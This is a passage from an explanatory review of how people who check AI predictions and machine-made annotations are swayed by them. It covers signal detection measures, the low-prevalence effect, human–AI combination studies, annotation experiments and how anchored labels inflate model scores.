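Expertise does not always protect people from misjudging predictions. Roy and colleagues also cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the share of cancers detected rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and fell by 14.5 points among the six who were best, effects that an average over all the readers would have hidden.

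### Cadets who answered first

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found much less deference. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

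Kahn and colleagues report that, on the easier images, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The researchers conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The trial counts cast doubt on that conclusion. The percentages appear to cover every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 such trials, or roughly 258, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. But cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, so in most of these trials they probably had the right answer before receiving the advice, and keeping an answer that the advice agrees with is not a rejection.

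The evidence is stronger for the difference in following wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it at an adjusted rate of 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the public. Military training could explain this difference, but so could familiarity with AI, which was much greater in 2025, when the cadets took part, than in 2022, when the public did.

Neither group showed much automation bias in the narrow sense of following an AI's advice more than a person's. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a person. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was, changing 8.5% of answers when they read that it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. This was sensible given what they were told, although the source described as well tested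 was no more accurate in the experiment.

The cadets had also given their own answers before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, but the aircraft task was also simple, since the cadets only had to compare aircraft with a guide.

### When accepting is a mistake

A high or low acceptance rate is not an error in itself. Suppose the only question is whether the dog in a photograph is a husky. The model answers correctly 90% of the time, and a person working alone 75% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, 1,000 photographs divide as follows.

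| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 675 | 225 |
| Model wrong | 75 | 25 |

The person and the model disagree about 300 photographs, and the model is right about 225 of them. A person who always accepts the model's answer leaves 100 errors, while one who always keeps their own answer leaves 250.

The person can improve on the model only by overriding it on photographs among the 75 that they get right and the model gets wrong. If they override it on 60 of those, but also on 30 of the 225 that the model gets right and they get wrong, errors fall from 100 to 70. If they always chose the right answer when the two differed, the only errors left would be the 25 photographs that both get wrong.

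Checkers can miss an error without being influenced by the prediction. In these 25, the person would have given the same wrong answer without seeing the model's. A project that wants to measure how much predictions sway its checkers has to subtract the mistakes they make when they label without seeing predictions.

The radiologists in the mammography experiment had a similar choice. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, so copying every one would have scored 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers scored about 62% and very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced readers followed too many wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong category about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right. If trusting the suggestions too much had been their only mistake, they would have scored at least 70%.

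Copying the AI's answers was a poor strategy in this study because 30% of them were deliberately wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would have scored about 79%, compared with 90% from copying. Some of the changed categories may have been borderline cases on which competent radiologists disagree, so the difference in quality might be smaller than these figures suggest.

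### Sensitivity and threshold

A checker can miss errors because wrong labels look right to them, or because they are reluctant to reject a label they doubt. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. Each label raises some doubt in the checker's mind. Wrong labels raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so a right "malamute" may raise more doubt than a wrong "husky". *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups are in the doubt they raise. The *threshold*, which psychologists also call the criterion, is the amount of doubt at which the checker rejects a label.

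If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong labels, two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(overcorrection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is −2.05.

The table compares two checkers who each see 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with wrong labels. It assumes that they replace every error they catch with the right answer.

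| | Cautious checker | Suspicious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 80% |
| Overcorrection rate | 2% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 20 |
| Right labels spoiled | 18 | 99 |
| Labels wrong after the check | 68 | 119 |

The two checkers are almost equally good at telling wrong labels from right ones, but the suspicious checker needs less doubt to reject a label. As a result, the suspicious checker finds 30 more errors than the other but also makes 81 more right labels wrong, leaving the file with more errors than it had before the check.

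The cautious checker, who misses half the errors, is doing about as well as possible. With a sensitivity of 2.05 and one label in ten wrong, no threshold leaves fewer than about 68 errors. Telling this checker to try harder to find mistakes would probably just lower the threshold. Greater sensitivity would help, and larger pictures or a guide to similar breeds might provide it. At a sensitivity of 3, the best threshold leaves about 34 errors.

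The best threshold depends on how often the model is wrong. If half the labels were wrong, the cautious checker would leave 260 errors and the suspicious one 155. The suspicious checker leaves fewer errors whenever the model's error rate is above about 23%.

Which checker is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 100 errors in 1,000 labels, the suspicious checker is better if missing an error does more than 2.7 times as much harm as changing a right label to a wrong one. That ratio is plausible when the error is a missed cancer, but less so when it is a wrong dog breed.

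Sensitivity and threshold also help describe how a prediction sways people. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type a correction made people reject fewer figures, both right and wrong, as a higher threshold would. A prediction that stops the checker from examining the picture at all does more damage, because it lowers sensitivity.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers found the same effect in radiologists and airport security staff, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports. Targets do not have to be extremely rare for this to happen.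 *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. For a person checking a machine's labels, the wrong labels are the targets, so 100 errors in 1,000 photographs means that 10% of the images contain a target.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that earlier research consistently traced this effect to the threshold, with little change in sensitivity. As targets become rare, people want more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Part of the effect can be physical habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people get used to giving the common response and give it too quickly. A checker who has clicked "correct" 50 times in a row may click it again before noticing that a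 poodle is labeled "wolf".

Raising the threshold is partly a reasonable response. If only 10 labels in 1,000 were wrong, a checker with a sensitivity of 2.05 would leave the fewest errors by rejecting a label only when very sure. The checker would then catch just 11% of the wrong labels and reduce the errors from 10 to about 9. This makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad. Airport staff and radiologists are there to find the rare case, so the higher threshold is a serious problem for them.

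People may need feedback to learn that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyu and colleagues in which people looked for abnormal blood cells. When participants learned after each answer whether it was right, both novices and experts raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect can even reverse, and they apply the rare category more broadly as examples of it become rarer.

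A checker who never learns which clicks were mistakes may therefore be less affected by rarity than people in the 2005 experiment. Eckman's listers, for instance, were no more sceptical of lists with more errors, although the lists' error rates differed by only a few percentage points.

Declining attention is harder to separate from rarity than the table of explanations suggests. In classic vigilance experiments, the signal appears so briefly that a momentary lapse is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays until the reader moves on. A photograph also stays in view, but the checker's mind may wander while looking at it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or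 50% of trials and linked misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. Rarity may therefore lead to inattention by making the task dull.

Overcorrections help distinguish lapses from a raised threshold. Suppose the suspicious checker starts clicking "correct" without looking on 30% of photographs. The catch rate falls from 80% to 56%, and the overcorrection rate falls in the same proportion, from 11% to 7.7%. If the checker had instead kept looking but raised the threshold until the catch rate was 56%, the overcorrection rate would have fallen to about 2.8%. Project staff who have the right answers for a sample of photographs can see which pattern their checkers follow. Shorter sessions are a suitable response to lapses, but would do little for a checker who is demanding more evidence.

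### People with AI against the better of the two

Researchers have asked across many tasks whether human judgement adds anything to a good model. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

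Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, so on average it would have been better to leave the task entirely to the stronger one.

When people were better than the AI, people and the AI together beat either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

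Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so people using the AI could have beaten the AI alone on both tasks. They came close to 95% on the birds but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In signal detection terms, they have the sensitivity to recognise the AI's mistakes.

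All of these experiments predate the models now in use. As models improve, adding a person makes the result worse on more tasks. In one later trial, described in the review by Sánchez, doctors had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. They scored 74% on written cases without the language model GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Results from breast screening are more favourable. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings, and did 44% less reading. This shows that the AI helped the radiologists, but not how much the radiologists added to the AI, because the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

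Other recent work suggests that people can trust a good model too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own impression as independent evidence. A person checking photo labels makes the same mistake if the model's agreement makes them doubly sure of "husky" when both relied on the dog's blue eyes.

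Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how people's trust changes with the errors they see. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the tool's record justified. Participants may have bid low partly because they had to write the instructions themselves and feared getting them wrong.

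People probably need practice with known answers to learn which predictions to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. With this feedback, people using AI outperformed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

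The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. People who had explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better of the two, while people who had both explanations and feedback did 0.30 better, though the second estimate is uncertain. Explanations may help only if people can find out when they are misleading. No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

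Feedback could also work against a checker whose model is rarely wrong. It would show which kinds of label the model gets wrong, but it would also repeatedly confirm that nearly every label is right. In the search experiments, people raised their threshold under that condition and missed more of the rare targets.

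## How confirmed labels compare with labels made independently

A prediction can sway a checker and still improve the result, as long as it is right more often than the checker would have been alone. So to learn whether confirmed labels are worse than independent ones, researchers have to compare the finished labels, not just show that people follow wrong suggestions. Linguists have made such comparisons since the early 1990s, when they compared correcting software's grammatical analyses with writing their own. The software in the older experiments is obsolete, but the results are still useful evidence about the people who corrected its output.

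### Correcting a program's grammar

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in a text a grammatical class, such as noun, adjective or past participle. The task has written rules, and most words have one right tag. For the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English, a program tagged the text and people corrected it. The project's leaders tested this method at the outset, and *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) reports the results.

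Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand and then corrected the program's tags in four others. The program's uncorrected tags differed from the reference standard on 9.6% of words.

| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Words with a wrong tag | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |

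Correcting the program's tags was faster, more accurate and more consistent than tagging by hand, and it removed more than half of the program's errors. One passage in the paper gives the corrected texts an error rate of 5.4%, the same as for hand tagging, but this appears to be a mistake.

The design favoured correcting in several ways. Everyone tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. Their training had included 15 hours of correcting and only six of tagging. The program had also learned from an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and Marcus and colleagues made the reference standard by converting that corpus's tags and correcting them by hand. If a questionable tag survived in both the program's output and the reference standard, an annotator who left it alone was scored as correct.

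Whether correcting helps also depends on who does it and how accurate the machine's first pass is. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, trained eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger on between ten and nearly 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected a tagger's version of the same sentences. Both knew linguistics well, but only one had tagged text before, and neither was a native speaker of English. The Penn Treebank's tags were the reference standard.

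| Annotator | First pass | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy when correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Best tagger (96.4% right) | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Experienced | Weak tagger (81.6% right) | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less experienced | Best tagger (96.4% right) | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less experienced | Weak tagger (81.6% right) | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less experienced annotator gained three percentage points in accuracy from the best tagger, which was more accurate than that annotator working alone. The experienced annotator was more accurate than the best tagger and gained nothing from it. With the weak tagger, the experienced annotator lost more than two points, and Fort and Sagot found the extra mistakes so obvious that they attributed them to lapses in concentration. Each figure covers only 25 sentences, so this loss amounts to about 12 words. Both annotators felt they had concentrated harder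 when tagging by hand, although they thought it left more room for oversights.

The experienced annotator's errors were also less scattered with the best tagger's suggestions than by hand. More of them matched the tagger's common errors, such as labeling a past participle as an adjective, which accounted for four of the roughly nine errors that remained. The less experienced annotator made the same mistake nine times in 50 sentences when working by hand, so the tagger was not its only source.

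The scores may slightly favour Fort and Sagot's taggers, because they had learned from other parts of the Penn Treebank. People had produced the Treebank's tags by correcting a program's output. Fort and Sagot judged the experienced annotator's hand tagging to be better than the reference standard.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023). Their task was to link each word in a Czech sentence to the word it depends on and name the relation. In "The dog chased the ball", for example, "dog" depends on "chased" as its subject. Their parser, a program that does this task automatically, got about 91% of words right on standard test texts and somewhat fewer on the texts in the experiment.

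Four annotators worked in two pairs with similar experience. On each text, one pair corrected the parser's analysis while the other started from scratch. The pairs swapped methods on the next text, so practice should have helped both methods about equally and nobody saw the same text twice. Annotators got 95.0% of words right when correcting and 94.5% when starting from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

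The people who had written the project's rules created the reference standard by comparing the four finished versions of each text and settling every difference. If both correctors accepted a parser error, the comparison would normally expose it, because the other pair would have written something else. It would not expose an error that all four annotators made.

Other aids improved accuracy more than the parser did. Some texts came with automatic rule checks and an earlier, handmade analysis of each sentence's meaning. With both aids, accuracy rose to 96.6% for people who corrected the parser's output and 96.8% for people who started from scratch.

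### The same sentences from two parsers

Average accuracy can stay the same while the labels move closer to one program's answers. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested for this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with five MIT students who had months of training and practice, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third student corrected the output of the parser Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of the parser RBG. The reviewers and correctors did not know whether they were looking at a person's work or a program's. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each of the three finished analyses. The table shows the share of words for which each parser matched the analysis on both the link and the relation.

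| Reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people wrote from scratch, but each scored three to four points higher than the other against labels corrected from its own output. A researcher who had only one set of corrected labels would have reported a difference between the parsers that neither the other corrected set nor the labels written from scratch support. Each parser also scored higher against labels corrected from the other's output than against labels written from scratch. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to predictions that the parsers share with each other but not with people.

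The fifth student judged the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. The judges preferred the link made from scratch in 64% of the 444 cases where it differed from the link in Turbo's corrected version, and in 61% of the 435 such cases for RBG. If the judges were right, starting from Turbo's output added wrong links to nearly 2% of the words. It raised Turbo's score for links by 4.6 points, so it distorted the score more than it damaged the labels.

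The loss of quality came mostly from errors that only one parser made. When a student had approved a link that only one of the parsers proposed, the judges preferred the version made from scratch about 78% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same link, the figure was 58%. For word classes and names of relations, it was close to 50%, as it would be if neither version were better.

The Penn Treebank experiment made a different comparison, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict it. Marcus and colleagues compared one person tagging by hand with one person correcting a program's tags. In the later experiment, two people worked on the version made from scratch and only one on each parser's version. A second reader removes many of the careless slips that count against hand tagging. The machine's first pass was also less accurate in the later experiment, at about 82%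 compared with about 90% for the Penn Treebank's program. A project with only one person per sentence may therefore get better labels by correcting a good program's output, while a project with two may do better to start from scratch.

### When the labels are a matter of interpretation

Grammar has rules that settle most disputes. Many projects now ask people to judge what a speaker means or feels, and more than one answer may be reasonable. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran experiments on this kind of task with 410 crowd workers. The main one used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers could apply any of 20 tags, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each quote in each of four conditions:

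- **Control:** workers saw no suggestions.
- **Text:** GPT-4's tags appeared below the quote as "Suggested tags".
- **Text with disclosure:** the same list appeared as "Suggested tags from AI".
- **Pre-filled:** the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's tags.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers who had them averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

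The suggestions did change the labels considerably. The table shows how many of GPT-4's tags the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | Control | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Full agreement was highest, at 38%, in the pre-filled condition, where accepting a tag took no effort. Overlap at the majority threshold varied by only six points across the three displays, so telling workers that the tags came from AI cannot have made much difference. These results fit anchoring better than automation bias.

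Such changes can alter a study's conclusions. In the control group, a majority applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to only four of the 200 quotes. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text, a majority applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think data mattered to far more of the speakers.

### How a model's score rises without a better model

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels as the reference standard for GPT-4's own tags. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

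F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It equals twice the number of tags that the model and the reference standard share, divided by the number of tags from the model plus the number in the reference standard.

For example, suppose a model tags 100 photographs of dogs as "playful". People working without suggestions tag 80 as playful, and 40 of these are among the model's 100. The model's precision is 40%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 80/180, or 0.44. Another group sees the model's tags before deciding, accepts 85 and adds 25 of its own, for a total of 110. F1 is now 170/210, or 0.81, although the model's tags are the same.

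GPT-4's average F1 score rose similarly, from 0.47 against the control group's labels to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. For one tag, about trust in community organisations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

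Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable. This makes sense when annotators label without seeing a machine's suggestion, but annotators who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because of it.

A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose half the photographs in a difficult set show huskies and half show malamutes. Five people label each photograph, either blind or with the label "husky" already on the screen. The chances in the first two rows are assumptions, and the other rows follow from them if the five people's errors are otherwise unrelated.

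| | Blind | "Husky" on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers "husky" when it is a husky | 80% | 95% |
| One person answers "husky" when it is a malamute | 30% | 80% |
| All five answer "husky" when it is a husky | 33% | 77% |
| All five answer "husky" when it is a malamute | 0.2% | 33% |
| The dog is a husky, given that all five say so | 99% | 70% |

When the five people see the label instead of working blind, the share of photographs they all call "husky" rises from about 17% to 55%. The share of those unanimous answers that are wrong also rises, from less than 1% to 30%, so anyone who judged the labels by agreement would wrongly conclude that they had improved a great deal.

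The Penn Treebank figures show a milder version of this effect. Correcting the program's tags, rather than tagging by hand, cut disagreement between annotators by 43% but errors by only 26%. Annotators tagging by hand got 5.4% of words wrong, so two of them would disagree on up to 10.8% of words if they never made the same mistake. They disagreed on 7.2%, which implies that both gave the same wrong tag to about 1.8% of words. The same calculation for the corrected texts gives about 2.0%. Correcting therefore seems to have removed mistakes that only one annotator made, but left about as many shared ones. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the reference standard.

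Agreement also rose in the other grammar experiments. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the increase they found to the parser's influence on the annotators. They count the extra consistency as a benefit, a conclusion they could draw only because they had measured accuracy separately and found that it did not fall.

### Whether suggestions teach people the task

GPT-4's higher score does not prove that workers accepted bad tags. The control group's tags were a weak reference standard because those workers were new to a complicated set of 20 tags and often disagreed. The suggestions may have helped workers who saw them notice tags they would otherwise have overlooked and learn how to apply the definitions. These workers reported that they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers.

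Models can find things that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people's remarks reveal about them, annotators labelled each text before seeing a language model's answer. The model found several cases the annotators had overlooked, including an Italian speaker's remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested the speaker was a vegetarian.

The evidence that workers learned anything from GPT-4 is weaker. People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in simple questions to test whether workers understood the task, and the failure rate did not change significantly when workers had suggestions. But these questions covered only cases that nearly everyone had agreed on beforehand, so they could not have shown improvement on hard cases.

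Comparing assisted and unassisted crowd workers cannot show which group was right. That would require labels from people who know the subject or the community well. To test whether workers learned from the suggestions, researchers could remove them and see whether workers who had used them tagged new quotes more accurately than workers who had not.

Berzak and colleagues' two-parser design would also help show whether workers learned from the suggestions or copied them. If suggestions mainly taught workers the definitions, GPT-4 should score about as well against labels made with Llama's suggestions as against labels made with its own. If workers mainly copied the suggestions, GPT-4 should score clearly better against the labels made with its own.

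Some teams have found little sign that a machine's answers influence the people checking them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When they then labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to checking. A test this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, and because it measured only agreement, it does not show which labels were better.

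### Two reference standards for the same X-rays

Comparisons of labels depend on the reference standard, and experts can disagree about that too. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student judged all 50 twice, once with an AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In the AI sessions, students gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The AI had been trained on the labels of a public collection, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that its answers matched those labels on 35 of the 50.

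Baltay and colleagues scored the students' answers against both the public labels and the judgement of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists. The panel members graded each X-ray independently, without seeing the public labels or the AI's answers, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They used a standard scale from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), where 1 means doubtful. The panel graded 23 of the 50 X-rays as 1, so the main analysis left those out.

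| Reference standard | X-rays | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Radiologist panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, the AI helped according to the public labels but not according to the panel.

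These results do not show that bad public labels created the whole benefit. Leaving out 23 X-rays makes any effect harder to detect, and on the remaining 27 the gain was not significant under the public labels either (p = 0.087). The estimated effects were also similar, with the AI raising the odds of a right answer by 23% in the first analysis and 16% in the second. Two other tests of the panel's 27 X-rays found a small, significant benefit.

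In a fairer test, Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 X-rays and changed only the labels of the panel's doubtful cases. The AI raised the odds of a right answer by less than 2% when they counted those cases as healthy, and by 11% when they counted them as diseased. Neither result was significant.

Judged by the public labels, most of the benefit came from the doubtful X-rays, where seeing the AI's answer led students to change 116 answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. Since the AI was trained on the same collection, students may have learned from it how borderline knees are labelled there, without getting any better at recognising disease.

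The panel doesn't provide a firm answer either. Its members agreed little before their discussion. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when people always agree, was 0.18 for the five grades and 0.38 for the simpler question of whether the knee was diseased. The panel also tended to give higher grades than the public collection, perhaps because its members used different cutoffs between grades. The study shows that two sets of expert labels can support different conclusions, but it doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

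The same uncertainty affects measures of how people check predictions. On the 27 clear X-rays, students accepted a wrong answer from the AI in 11.4% of their judgements according to the public labels, but in 7.8% according to the panel. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate according to the public labels, but slightly, though not significantly, more accurate according to the panel. A project that reports a catch rate therefore also needs to report who decided which predictions were wrong and how often those people agreed.

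### When confirmed labels train the next model

When a team trains its next model on checked labels, the model also learns from the errors that checkers missed. How much harm these errors do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show grey malamutes and, for simplicity, that a new model learns the most common label for each kind of picture.

If 100 wrong labels are scattered evenly across the collection, about 90 of the 100 grey malamutes still have the right label. The new model learns to label grey malamutes "malamute" and gets all of them right. It also learns the other kinds of picture correctly, so it is more accurate than its training labels.

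Now suppose that the first model called all 100 grey malamutes "husky" and got everything else right. Checkers catch 40 of the errors and type "malamute". The other 60 labels are still wrong, so "husky" is still the most common label for grey malamutes. The new model therefore labels all 100 "husky", and the 40 corrections have no effect. If the checkers had caught 60, the new model would have labelled them all "malamute" and made no errors.

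In this simplified case, the result depends on whether checkers catch more than half of each kind of error, which an average catch rate does not show. Checking ten times as many photographs in the same way wouldn't help, because 60% of the grey malamutes would still be labelled "husky".

Real models do not follow such a strict rule. They can memorise individual wrong labels, and scattered errors do significant harm when a class has only a few examples. But extra data tends to dilute scattered errors, whereas a model learns a repeated error as if it were a real pattern.

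Checked predictions are especially likely to contain repeated errors, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar items and checkers may find it convincing each time. The experienced annotator in Fort and Sagot's study made more scattered errors when labelling by hand and more of the tagger's typical errors when correcting its output. A project that switches from hand labelling to correction could therefore have fewer errors in total but still train a worse model.

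Repeated errors are also harder to find afterwards. Marcus and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the Penn Treebank's tags were wrong. To reduce this to about 1%, they planned to retrain a tagger on the corrected text and settle the cases where its output differed from the existing tags. This is a good way to find isolated slips, but the retrained tagger would probably have learned any mistake that annotators had approved repeatedly, and its output would have matched the wrong tags. The published version of the Treebank also left out the tags that annotators had rejected, so users could not see which tags people had changed.

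Many training labels now receive no human check. Langner and colleagues had a large language model label 10,000 texts, and their annotators checked 200 of them. The researchers then used the model's labels to train four smaller models. Checking 2% of the texts can give an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, but it corrects few of the errors that the smaller models will learn from.

Tests can hide the problem if their labels come from the same process. Berzak and colleagues had students annotate 300 sentences from the part of the Penn Treebank used to test taggers. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one version. The reviewed versions agreed on 95.7% of tags. Taggers trained on the Treebank had scored above 97% against its published tags for more than a decade. The taggers may have been better at the task than the students, but they had also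 learned patterns particular to the Treebank, including any repeated mistakes.

In the malamute example, suppose the test photographs went through the same check as the training photographs, so that 60 of every 100 grey malamutes have the label "husky". The new model, which calls them all "husky", would score 60% on these malamutes, while a model that recognised every one as a malamute would score 40%.

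## Ways of arranging the check

Confirmed labels can keep a model's repeated errors, and a test made from the same labels will not expose them. Project organizers can instead ask people to decide before they see the prediction, send them only the cases where the model's confidence is low, or show them evidence without a prediction. They can also plant items with known answers or have people label a random sample without seeing the predictions, but these two methods mainly measure how well the check works.

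### Deciding before seeing the prediction

The software can ask the checker for a label before showing the model's prediction, so that the prediction cannot influence the checker's first answer. A checker might type "malamute", then see that the model predicted "husky" and either keep or change the answer. Like an independent check, this requires a blind label for every photograph, but the same person makes the final decision after seeing the prediction.

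Psychologists call designs like this *cognitive forcing*, because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to choose an ingredient first, click a button to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

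| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which implies that people in the forcing designs also made less use of good suggestions. When the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The table pools the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

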